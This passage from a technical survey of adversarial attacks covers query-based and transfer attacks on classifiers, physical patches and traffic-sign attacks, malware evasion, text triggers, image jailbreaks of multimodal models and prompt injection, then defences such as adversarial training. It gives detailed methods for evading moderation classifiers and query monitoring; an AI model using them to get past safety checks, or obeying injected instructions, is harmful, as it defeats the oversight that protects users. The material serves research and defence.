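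*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) shifts all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a direction u, a list of n random numbers from a bell curve, and measures the slope of the loss along it. After m such directions, he multiplies each by its measured slope and takes the average:

g ≈ (1/m) Σ uₖ · (L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)) / 2σ

where σ sets the size of the shift. Directions along which the loss rises count positively and those along which it falls count negatively. Whatever in them has no bearing on the loss tends to cancel.

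Measuring the loss along random directions can save queries. Suppose that the loss is linear, its slopes for all 150,528 pixel values have the same size, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of ε and about 3,010 queries, 1% of the number needed to measure every slope. If he measures pixel values one at a time, he learns 1% of the slopes, and moving those values by ε gives him 1% of the effect that a white-box attacker would get. If he uses 1,505 random directions instead, he gets an estimate for every value, but the noise is √(n/m) = 10 times as large as the slope. The estimated sign is right for about 54% of the values and wrong for 46%, so moving every value by ε according to these signs gives him the difference, about 8% of the white-box effect.

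That may be enough against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest bit of pixel values, which is a sixteenth of a budget of 16/255. In practice, the attacker spreads queries over many small steps, as in PGD.

All these estimates depend on tiny differences between scores, so a little randomness inside the model can drown them.

### Only a label

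Finite differences are useless if the service returns only a label. A small change alters the label only at the boundary between two classes, so that is where the attacker has to work. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that is already on the wrong side and moves it closer and closer to the original:

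1. Start from random noise that the model does not give the original's label. For a targeted attack, start from a photograph of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Ask the model for the label. If the image is still on the wrong side, keep it; if not, go back and try another direction.
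5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become negligible.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways steps.

In one targeted run, the Boundary Attack started from an image of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it to resemble an image of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries a human could see only a cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Running the attack until it could improve no further took an average of 1.2 million queries per image against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients, but the changes it found were, if anything, slightly larger.

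Brendel and colleagues also tried their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers. Most of the changes to the images had to be much larger, and some left faint visible noise.

The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the non-adversarial side of the boundary, although the model's answer to each of these steps carries some information about where the boundary runs. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses these answers. The attack repeats three operations.

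It begins by finding the boundary on the line between the original and the current misclassified image. Each query at the midpoint halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to a thousandth. At the boundary, the attack adds small random changes u₁, …, u_B to the image and records φ = +1 if the model is still wrong and −1 if it is right again. The average

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

then points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region. It is the random-direction estimate again, with a yes or no in place of a measured slope. Finally, the attack takes a step in that direction, halving it until the model is still wrong at the end of it. The line from there back to the original usually crosses the boundary at a closer point than before, and the attack starts again from that point. It stops making progress when the right-angled direction points straight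 away from the original, which means that no nearby point on the boundary is closer.

The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and altered images for 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. For comparison, changing every value in such an image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
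| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Forcing the model to output a chosen label takes far more queries than causing any error. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the harder goal and partly to the starting point, an arbitrary picture of the target class from which the search can get stuck. Later work has further reduced the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original, without locating the boundary along either. If only one fools the model, that direction is better.

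Attacks that use only the model's output labels are also useful for testing defences. Some defences only hide the gradients that other attacks need, which doesn't hinder an attack that never uses gradients. FGSM, a gradient attack, failed completely against defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken by other means. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, still worked, with changes to the input not much larger than on an undefended network.

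### No queries at all

An attacker who sends nothing to the target can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. According to MITRE, public datasets, downloadable models and published descriptions of a company's architecture help to build a realistic surrogate. If the attacker can query the target, he can also have it label his own images and train a surrogate on those labels. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that training on the target's labels had worked for simple images such as digits but that nobody had shown it to work for natural photographs, and *GenAttack* (2018) called it hardly feasible for large models. Attackers of today's multimodal models, which take images as well as text, usually download an open image model instead.

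An attack transfers better the more the two models' slopes agree. In the linear picture with slopes of equal size, if the signs agree for 60% of the pixels, a change computed on the surrogate has 60 − 40 = 20% of its full effect on the target. If the models were unrelated, the signs would agree half the time and nothing would transfer. The signs agree more often between networks trained on similar data, perhaps because these networks share non-robust features.

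Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because the attacker must produce a particular label on a model whose boundaries they have never seen. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label scores higher than all the others. Two models may use similar features to recognize a dog but have different classes next to "dog". A change that works only partly on the target model can therefore push the image out of "dog" and into a class the attacker did not choose.

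Using several surrogates helps filter out what is peculiar to each. Suppose every model's slopes consist of a part common to all models and an equally large part of its own. One surrogate's slopes then have a correlation of 0.5 with the target's. Averaging four surrogates halves the size of their own parts and raises the correlation to 0.63. With more surrogates, the correlation approaches 0.71 but cannot exceed it, because the target's own part remains unknown.

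### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested targeted transfer on ten commercial multimodal models. Their surrogates were three open versions of CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers that lie close together when image and caption match. The attack changes a source photograph, within an L∞ limit of 16/255, so that CLIP's numbers for it move towards those of an unrelated target photograph and its captions, and away from those of the source's own captions. It took 300 gradient steps per image, about four minutes on one graphics card, and sent nothing to the commercial models until the images were finished.

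To avoid fitting the surrogates' quirks, the attack also crops the images at random, switches off random parts of the networks, and penalises changes that suit one surrogate better than another. It matches the outputs of several late layers, whereas earlier attacks mostly matched the output of CLIP's final layer.

Nie and colleagues chose those layers after comparing how different networks represent the same 1,000 pictures. For each network, one can tabulate how similar its representations of every pair of pictures are, and their measure of similarity between two networks equals 1 if the tables are proportional. Some late layers of CLIP were more similar to the image-processing part of another model than CLIP's final layer was. This fits the idea that transfer relies on shared representations, but they acknowledge that similarity alone does not establish that an attack will transfer.

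They counted success by comparing descriptions. The commercial model described both the altered image and the real target image, a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 was a success. Over 1,000 image pairs the average was 77.1%:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grok (4.3 in the results, 4.1 Fast in the list of models) | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.7% |
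| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% |
| Step 3.7 | 70.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 64.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 62.3% |

This count is generous. The judge's instructions allow a score above 0.5 for descriptions that share a subject but miss details, and some images only partly fooled the models. When the source was a motorboat and the target a field of sheep, several models described sheep inside a vehicle, and a few described the picture as looking manipulated. With the strictest thresholds, success rates on many models fell close to zero. Even under the generous count, the weakest of the older attacks in the same test had an average success rate of only 0.6%.

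A more practical test measured whether the altered images could get past content moderation. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe images before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 65.7% before and 1.0% afterwards. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them. On GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the success rate of the ordinary targeted attack from 64% to 70%.

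Adding surrogates raised the success rate with diminishing returns, much as in the simple calculation above. On six of the commercial models, sets of one or two surrogates gave success rates between 60.0% and 74.9%, three gave 81.4% and four gave 82.2%. How the attacker used the surrogates mattered at least as much, since an older method, M-Attack, reached only 39.7% on the same six models with the same three surrogates. The full attack's success rate also fell with smaller budgets, to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

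These success rates may not be permanent. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but M-Attack averaged 36.2% across the ten models in the 2026 test. The two tests may have counted success differently, so the newer models may not explain the whole drop.

### Changing the input by hand

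An attacker can also modify an input by hand, as spammers do when they reword messages by guesswork, without any of this computation. If a filter blocks a message with a link but passes the same message without it, the link affects the decision, and the attacker can try disguising or replacing it. This is a crude form of finite differences in which the attacker changes a word, a logo or a section of a file instead of a pixel. Because these parts are large, changing one can flip the label, so the attacker doesn't need the model's scores.

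A good first guess saves an attacker most of the work. According to MITRE, attackers may find one in technical blogs, conference papers by the target company's researchers, and published analyses of weaknesses in the same class of model. The change to the input does not have to be small, provided the input still serves its purpose. For example, an advertisement can look odd as long as people can read it.

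The method is limited to what a person can think of, so nobody working by hand would find a faint pattern spread over 150,528 values. But the method needs no machine-learning skill, and people have used it to get past commercial products.

### Queries, monitoring and reliability

| Route | What the target must reveal | Queries to the target per input | What a monitor could notice | How the attacker knows it works |
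|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | Scores | Thousands to millions | Long runs of nearly identical inputs | Watches the scores change |
| Boundary-following | A label | About 1,000 to over a million | The same | Always holds an image the target gets wrong |
| Transfer | Nothing | None, or one to check | At most the finished input | Doesn't, until he uses it |
| Manual modification | Whether the input passed | A handful if the guess is good | A few variations on one input | Sees it pass |

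The more queries an attack needs, the longer it takes and the more likely it is to be detected. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. They also point out that a provider can treat a burst of very similar queries as fraud and block it, which would stop the attacks that use the most queries first. Nie and colleagues still cite the query-based methods of 2017 to 2019 as representative, but they call transfer the more practical threat because it relies so little on feedback from the target.

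An attacker who relies on transfer with a 77% success rate can expect about one image in four to fail, and he cannot tell which without querying the target. He can also combine transfer with queries. Chen and colleagues describe a variant of the Boundary Attack that uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its steps, which greatly reduces the number of queries. The reduction depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

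### Testing on an offline copy

All the monitoring in the table happens at the target, so it can't detect anything the attacker does on his own computer. If he has a copy of the model that the target runs, for instance because the company built it on a public model or ships it inside a product, he can test a million variations without anyone seeing a query. He then sends only an input that he knows will work. If he can also read the copy's parameters, he can use the gradient instead of black-box methods. MITRE describes this kind of attack preparation as difficult to mitigate because it takes place offline.

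An attacker who has only a surrogate can test a change offline to estimate whether it will work on the company's model, but he can't be certain. He can improve the estimate by computing the change without one or two of his surrogates and then testing it on those, because success on a model not used in the computation is stronger evidence of transfer. Even an exact copy goes out of date when the company updates its model, and preprocessing on the server, such as resizing an image, can spoil a change that worked offline. The company may have its best chance to notice the attacker earlier, when he downloads the copy. If the files are on its own servers, its access records contain some information about who downloaded them.

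## What changes when the input is a physical object, a program or a text?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can set each pixel and give the image directly to the model. An attacker targeting a car controls only an object by the road, and the car's camera takes the picture. A malware author can rewrite the file, but it still has to run. A spammer can replace a word in a message but can't change it by 3%, the way an attacker can change a pixel's brightness.

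### Physical objects

If the camera moves, the tiny adjustments in an altered image land on different pixels, which affect the model's output differently, and much of their combined effect cancels out, as it does with random noise. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe other obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*: a camera may not register very small changes, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't alter the background behind the object.

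Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the moving camera by including its movements in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

maximise the average over t of [ ln P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a different distance or different lighting, and t(x′) is the picture the model would receive. The function d measures the visible difference between the altered and the original object, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack. Athalye and colleagues computed d in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

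Averaging the logarithm of the probability steers the attack towards changes that work from every side. Suppose one surface pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.4 from both. The first pattern has the higher average probability (0.50 against 0.40), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.9 against −2.3), so the attack selects the second. With a thousand possible labels, a probability of 0.4 is often enough to make the target label the top prediction.

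At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the object's surface colours for each view, and adjusts the colours along the average gradient. For a solid object, the attacker must also compute the gradient through the 3D rendering. This is simple for a fixed viewpoint, because each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the surface, plus a constant.

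Athalye and colleagues attacked a standard ImageNet classifier whose parameters they had. The classifier gave their altered flat images the label they had chosen in 96.4% of random views on average, and did the same for simulated solid objects in 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object or image.

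### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. An adversarial patch is a small picture that replaces part of the scene. The attacker may choose its colours freely but has no control over anything outside it, so the perturbation budget becomes a limit on area. Brown and colleagues trained the patch p to solve

maximise the average over x, l and t of ln P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

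where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a random rotation and rescaling t. Because the average also runs over many images, the patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. One person can compute it and anyone else can print it.

In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well as a patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet classifiers must give one label to a photograph of several things, so they learn to pick out the most conspicuous one, and a computed patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. The patch did not transfer well. It had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when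 it filled a large part of the picture.

More recent tests differ on how well patches work once printed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches computed on two object detectors stayed effective after printing and filming, and also worked on detectors the attack had not used. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that 30 kinds of printed patch weakened when photographed from farther away. The detectors' average precision, a score that counts both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The patches were also most effective when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on.

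A machine's mechanics can also weaken an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested patches on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The attacks worked on a real robot, but less well than in simulation. The paper attributes the difference to clutter, motion blur and distorted perspective, and adds that a real robot smooths its movements, which partly makes up for a few wrong decisions.

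### Traffic signs, from the laboratory to commercial cars

The best-known physical attack is the set of black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a real stop sign in 2017. They optimised the stickers' average effect over real photographs taken at different distances and angles as well as simulated views, since simulation can miss physical effects. A mask confined the change to patches shaped like graffiti, and an extra term in the objective penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier assigned their chosen label to all the laboratory images and to 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

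Eykholt and colleagues had built the sign classifier they attacked and had its parameters. It also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector that can find signs in a whole scene. They mention that another group had failed to fool existing detectors with physical signs, and say they have since extended their own method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system.

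Tests of such attacks on several commercial cars came later. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars of popular US brands, from model years 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including Eykholt's, and computed each on two surrogate models. Two of the cars displayed recognized stop signs and three displayed recognized speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

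All three runs failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring to other models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One used Eykholt's attack, which had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original tests, so success on academic models did not predict which attack would work on a car. The test could also have missed attacks that work only occasionally, since it used three runs per combination, at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park.

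Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures may be a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for a second or more, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but making a false sign appear takes only one success.

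Suppose a car memorizes any sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time hides it for the whole approach only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. An attack that creates a false sign with just 10% probability each time gets it displayed on the dashboard 65% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, but a hiding attack still has to succeed throughout the approach, while a false sign has to be detected only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memorization, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even in a white-box setting.

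Memorization doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, though. The only car without memorization displayed the stop sign in every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own models probably account for much of the result.

False signs have done better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector mistakes for traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past these pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The paper shares two authors with the test on four cars.

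The image generator seems to help the attack transfer between detectors. An older attack that adjusts individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was computed on and mostly under 5% on others. Over eight detectors it averaged 17.0%, compared with 82.7% for the generated pictures. In the tests on cars, Ma and colleagues counted a success when the sign appeared on the display. They tested only in simulation whether a vehicle would stop, and it did in all ten runs. The disguise is imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% saw a real sign in the generated pictures, but no more than 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

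### Programs that must still run

A malware author doesn't need to keep his changes small or invisible, because nobody looks at a program's bytes the way people look at a photograph. The detector extracts a feature vector from the program and judges that. The vector might be a list of ones and zeros that record which permissions an Android app requests, which system functions it calls and which web addresses its code contains. The gradient shows which of these features to change, but the attacker then has the difficulty of producing a working app with the changed features.

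*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) describes the inverse feature-mapping problem. A malware detector can compute features from an app, but there is no general way to turn the features back into an app, and some feature vectors don't correspond to any working program. If malware steals text messages, for instance, deleting its permission to read them might lower the detector's score, but it would also stop the theft. Researchers therefore distinguish attacks in feature space, which change only the feature values, from attacks in problem space, which change the software.

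A change to working software usually alters several features at once. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for those that change without the attacker wanting them to. The paper presented an attack that copies pieces of harmless apps into malware, and tested it with a dataset of 170,000 Android apps.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the side effects of editing an app can mislead an attacker. If a detector adds up weighted features, as the spam filter does, hiding the app's most incriminating feature can add another feature whose weight cancels the gain. Adding a harmless feature with a weight of −0.5 is then the better choice. To find such choices automatically, the attack uses a table E that records how each available edit changes each feature. If w is the list of weights, wᵀE gives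 each edit's effect on the score, including side effects, and the attacker chooses edits from that list instead of choosing features from w.

Scano and colleagues also checked whether the modified malware still worked. Earlier researchers had mostly checked that an app could be installed and started, but Scano's team ran the original and the modified app on a real phone and compared the system functions that each called. The table shows the results for their own attack, the 2019 attack and ADE, an attack from 2020. For ADE they used apps that its developers had released, because its code produced no working app from their own samples.

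| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Behaved as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 2019 attack, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2019 attack, one fault repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2019 attack, two faults repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 (the paper gives both) |
| ADE, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

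Every app in the third row would have passed an installation test, but none of them ran. The repaired 2019 attack changed an average of 913.5 components per app and made the file 24% larger. DroidBreaker hides a few suspicious components and adds a few harmless ones that never run. It changed 8.6 components and made the file 0.17% larger.

These figures are for white-box attacks. In a black-box test with at most 40 queries per app, DroidBreaker got 85% to 100% of the malware past four academic detectors. When Scano and colleagues corrected for apps that no longer worked, the rate fell to between 78% and 92%. The same correction cut the best result of a competing attack from 93% to 53%. The detectors were trained on apps from 2014 to 2019, so the figures may not apply to detectors trained on newer malware.

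Commercial scanners were harder to evade. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, reduced the figure to 22%, so some of the drop had nothing to do with machine learning. About nine engines still flagged the average modified app, so whether the malware evades detection depends on which engine the victim uses.

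### Text and the gaps between tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which can be characters, words or parts of words. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them in the small steps that PGD takes. The attacker can still compute a gradient, because the model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, but following the gradient usually leads to numbers that don't correspond to any token. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to choose which substitutions to try.

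Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, turned these suggestions into an attack on a classifier that reads text character by character. The classifier represents each position in the text as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is there is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

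(slope for b) − (slope for a)

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the slope of the loss for every character at every position. If the slope at some position is 0.3 for the current character and 1.2 for another, replacing the first with the second should raise the loss by about 0.9. Testing every possible single-character swap directly in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take 13,800 forward runs.

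The estimate is less reliable than for pixels because it assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole jump from 0 to 1, whereas PGD relies on the slope only for a very short step. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text, recomputes the slopes for each, and adds another change. On short news items, the attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. In one item, changing a single letter of "mood" moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. People classified 85.7% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 87.5% of the originals.

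Whole words are harder to swap, because a different word often changes the meaning. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer, so a changed answer doesn't mean the attacker has fooled it. A perturbation budget for text therefore has to limit the change in meaning, which no simple measure captures. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right.

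### Universal adversarial triggers

An attacker who doesn't have to preserve the original wording has more freedom. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that cause a chosen error when placed in front of almost any text. These phrases are the textual counterpart of a patch. The name is confusing because "trigger" also means something that activates a backdoor, whereas the search finds these phrases in a normally trained model where nobody has planted them.

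The search minimises the average loss for the attacker's label over many texts:

1. Start with a filler phrase, such as "the" repeated three times, and put it in front of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the average gradient g of the loss with respect to each token of the phrase.
3. For each position, score every token in the vocabulary by (e′ − e) · g, where e is the list of numbers that represents the present token and e′ the list for the candidate. The lowest scores promise the largest fall in the loss.
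4. Test the best candidates on the batch, keep the phrases that work best, and repeat.

Step 3 reuses HotFlip's estimate, applying it to the model's internal representation of the tokens. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, but it took longer to converge.

Adding a three-word phrase to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The effect was even larger when a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, Wallace and colleagues found five words that each cut accuracy from about 91% to 1% or less, on a model they had not used in their search for these words. Many of the words were ordinary and matched known biases in the training data, which makes them similar to non-robust features in images.

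All these models are long out of date. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that the phrases are ungrammatical, so simple checks can catch them, and looks for phrases that read naturally. Researchers have since used gradient-guided searches to find suffixes that make chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Images as a way into multimodal models

A multimodal model that accepts images gives the attacker back the small steps that text denies him. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual design with the formula

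y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

where I is an image, p a text prompt and y the model's answer. The vision encoder f_v and the tokenizer f_t convert the image and the prompt into lists of numbers in the same space, and the language model f_l processes both together.

The text half of this input is limited to tokens in the vocabulary. The image half can vary almost continuously, since each pixel has 256 levels in each colour and the encoder's output changes gradually as they change. An attacker with the parameters can choose any target answer, compute the gradient of its loss back through the language model and the vision encoder to the pixels, and run ordinary PGD. He can adjust 150,528 values in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 20 discrete choices in a suffix of 20 tokens.

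A language model that accepts images has no separate defence against altered ones unless its developers add one. Burbano and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a single altered image made models comply with a wide range of harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse. Images altered to fool one model can also work against commercial multimodal models whose parameters are secret.

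### Prompt injection

An attacker may not need to compute anything to misdirect a language model. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into data that the model is only supposed to process, and the model follows them. For instance, an email that an assistant has to summarise might contain an instruction to forward other emails. The model reads the text correctly but treats part of the data as a command, whereas a model fooled by an adversarial example misjudges what the data is.

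MITRE lists prompt injection separately from adversarial data. The usual terms for adversarial examples don't fit prompt injection well, because the injected text may be long and easy to read, and there is often no "correct label" for it to change. The two also need different defenses. A vision system that resisted all pixel changes of up to 8/255 would still read an attacker's sign and might obey it, while a model that never followed instructions in its data could still mistake a turtle for a rifle.

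One way to tell an injected instruction from a faint pattern of pixels is to replace the input with a plain description of what a person would see or read in it. Only the instruction should still work. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) in effect ran this test for instructions. It considers robots that read notices and labels in their surroundings, but it fed the text directly to the language model instead of having a camera read it. Its success rates therefore measure only how often the model obeys the text, and the paper treats them as an upper limit because a real camera would misread some of it.

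Text is also a physical input when a system reads it through a camera. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers smart glasses that answer questions about what the wearer sees. An attacker can put up plausible-looking text without knowing what the wearer will ask. The attack depends on the text's appearance as well as its wording, because the camera has to capture it despite distance, blur and poor light.

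Burbano and colleagues found an attack that depends on both a sign's wording and its colours. They tested DriveLM, a driving system, running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a scene where pedestrians were crossing the road. When they added a sign with the word "Proceed", the system still correctly decided to stop. When they kept the word but slightly changed the sign's colours, the system decided to drive on. Both signs had the same word, so the word alone can't explain the difference. The word still mattered, because the attack works through the model's ability to read it.

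The attack searches for a sign's wording together with its colour, font, size and position, so that one sign works across many images of a scene. The attacker needs only to see the model's answers and know its task and standing instructions. In simulation, the highest success rates were 95.5% on a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% on DriveLM and 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%.

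Text alone can also produce borderline cases. Wallace and colleagues inserted phrases into passages that a model searched for answers, and the model then gave the attacker's answer to between 14% and 50% of "why" questions, depending on the model. They imagined an attacker editing a web page that a search engine or home assistant reads. Many prompt injections arrive the same way, but these phrases contained no instruction, and the models of 2019 could not have followed one. Paraphrasing the phrases would probably have removed most of their effect, whereas an instruction usually keeps its meaning when reworded.

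Burbano's sign falls under prompt injection in MITRE's categories. An analyst who used only that entry would miss the search over colours and fonts. The "Proceed" sign had failed without that search.

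## How well can models be defended against adversarial examples?

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. On CIFAR-10 this has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 74%, but it takes a lot of computing. Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes. Many other published defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them.

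### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which projected gradient descent (PGD) solves approximately. The developer tries to find the outer minimum by running PGD on a batch of images against the current parameters at each training step, then adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack has to run again at each step because an example that fooled the model earlier in training may no longer fool it.

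The developer computes each step as if δ were fixed, even though changing θ also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. It says that the slope of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the slope of the loss with δ held at its worst value. Deep networks are not quite smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

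The attack used in training has to be strong. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step FGSM examples learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces, and PGD still defeated them. The network also has to be large. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images learned nothing useful when trained on PGD examples, and gave every image the same label.

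Making a classifier robust can lower its ordinary accuracy, as the two-feature classifier described earlier shows. Feature B separates the two classes better than feature A does, but B's averages are only +0.01 and −0.01. If both features follow bell curves, the best ordinary classifier is right 87% of the time, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 cuts that to 25%. That change is twice the size of B's average, so B is useless under attack and adversarial training gives it no weight. The new classifier relies on A alone and is right 69% of the time without an attack and 68% with one. Its ordinary accuracy is 18 points lower because B did help to predict the label.

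### Current robust accuracy and what it costs

Running a ten-step attack on every training image makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. More data also helps, so they added 300 million AI-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

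In April 2026 that network still led RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but the maintainers also record a lower accuracy when someone finds a better attack. The table adds the best result from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and a RobustBench result for ImageNet, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

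| Network | L∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
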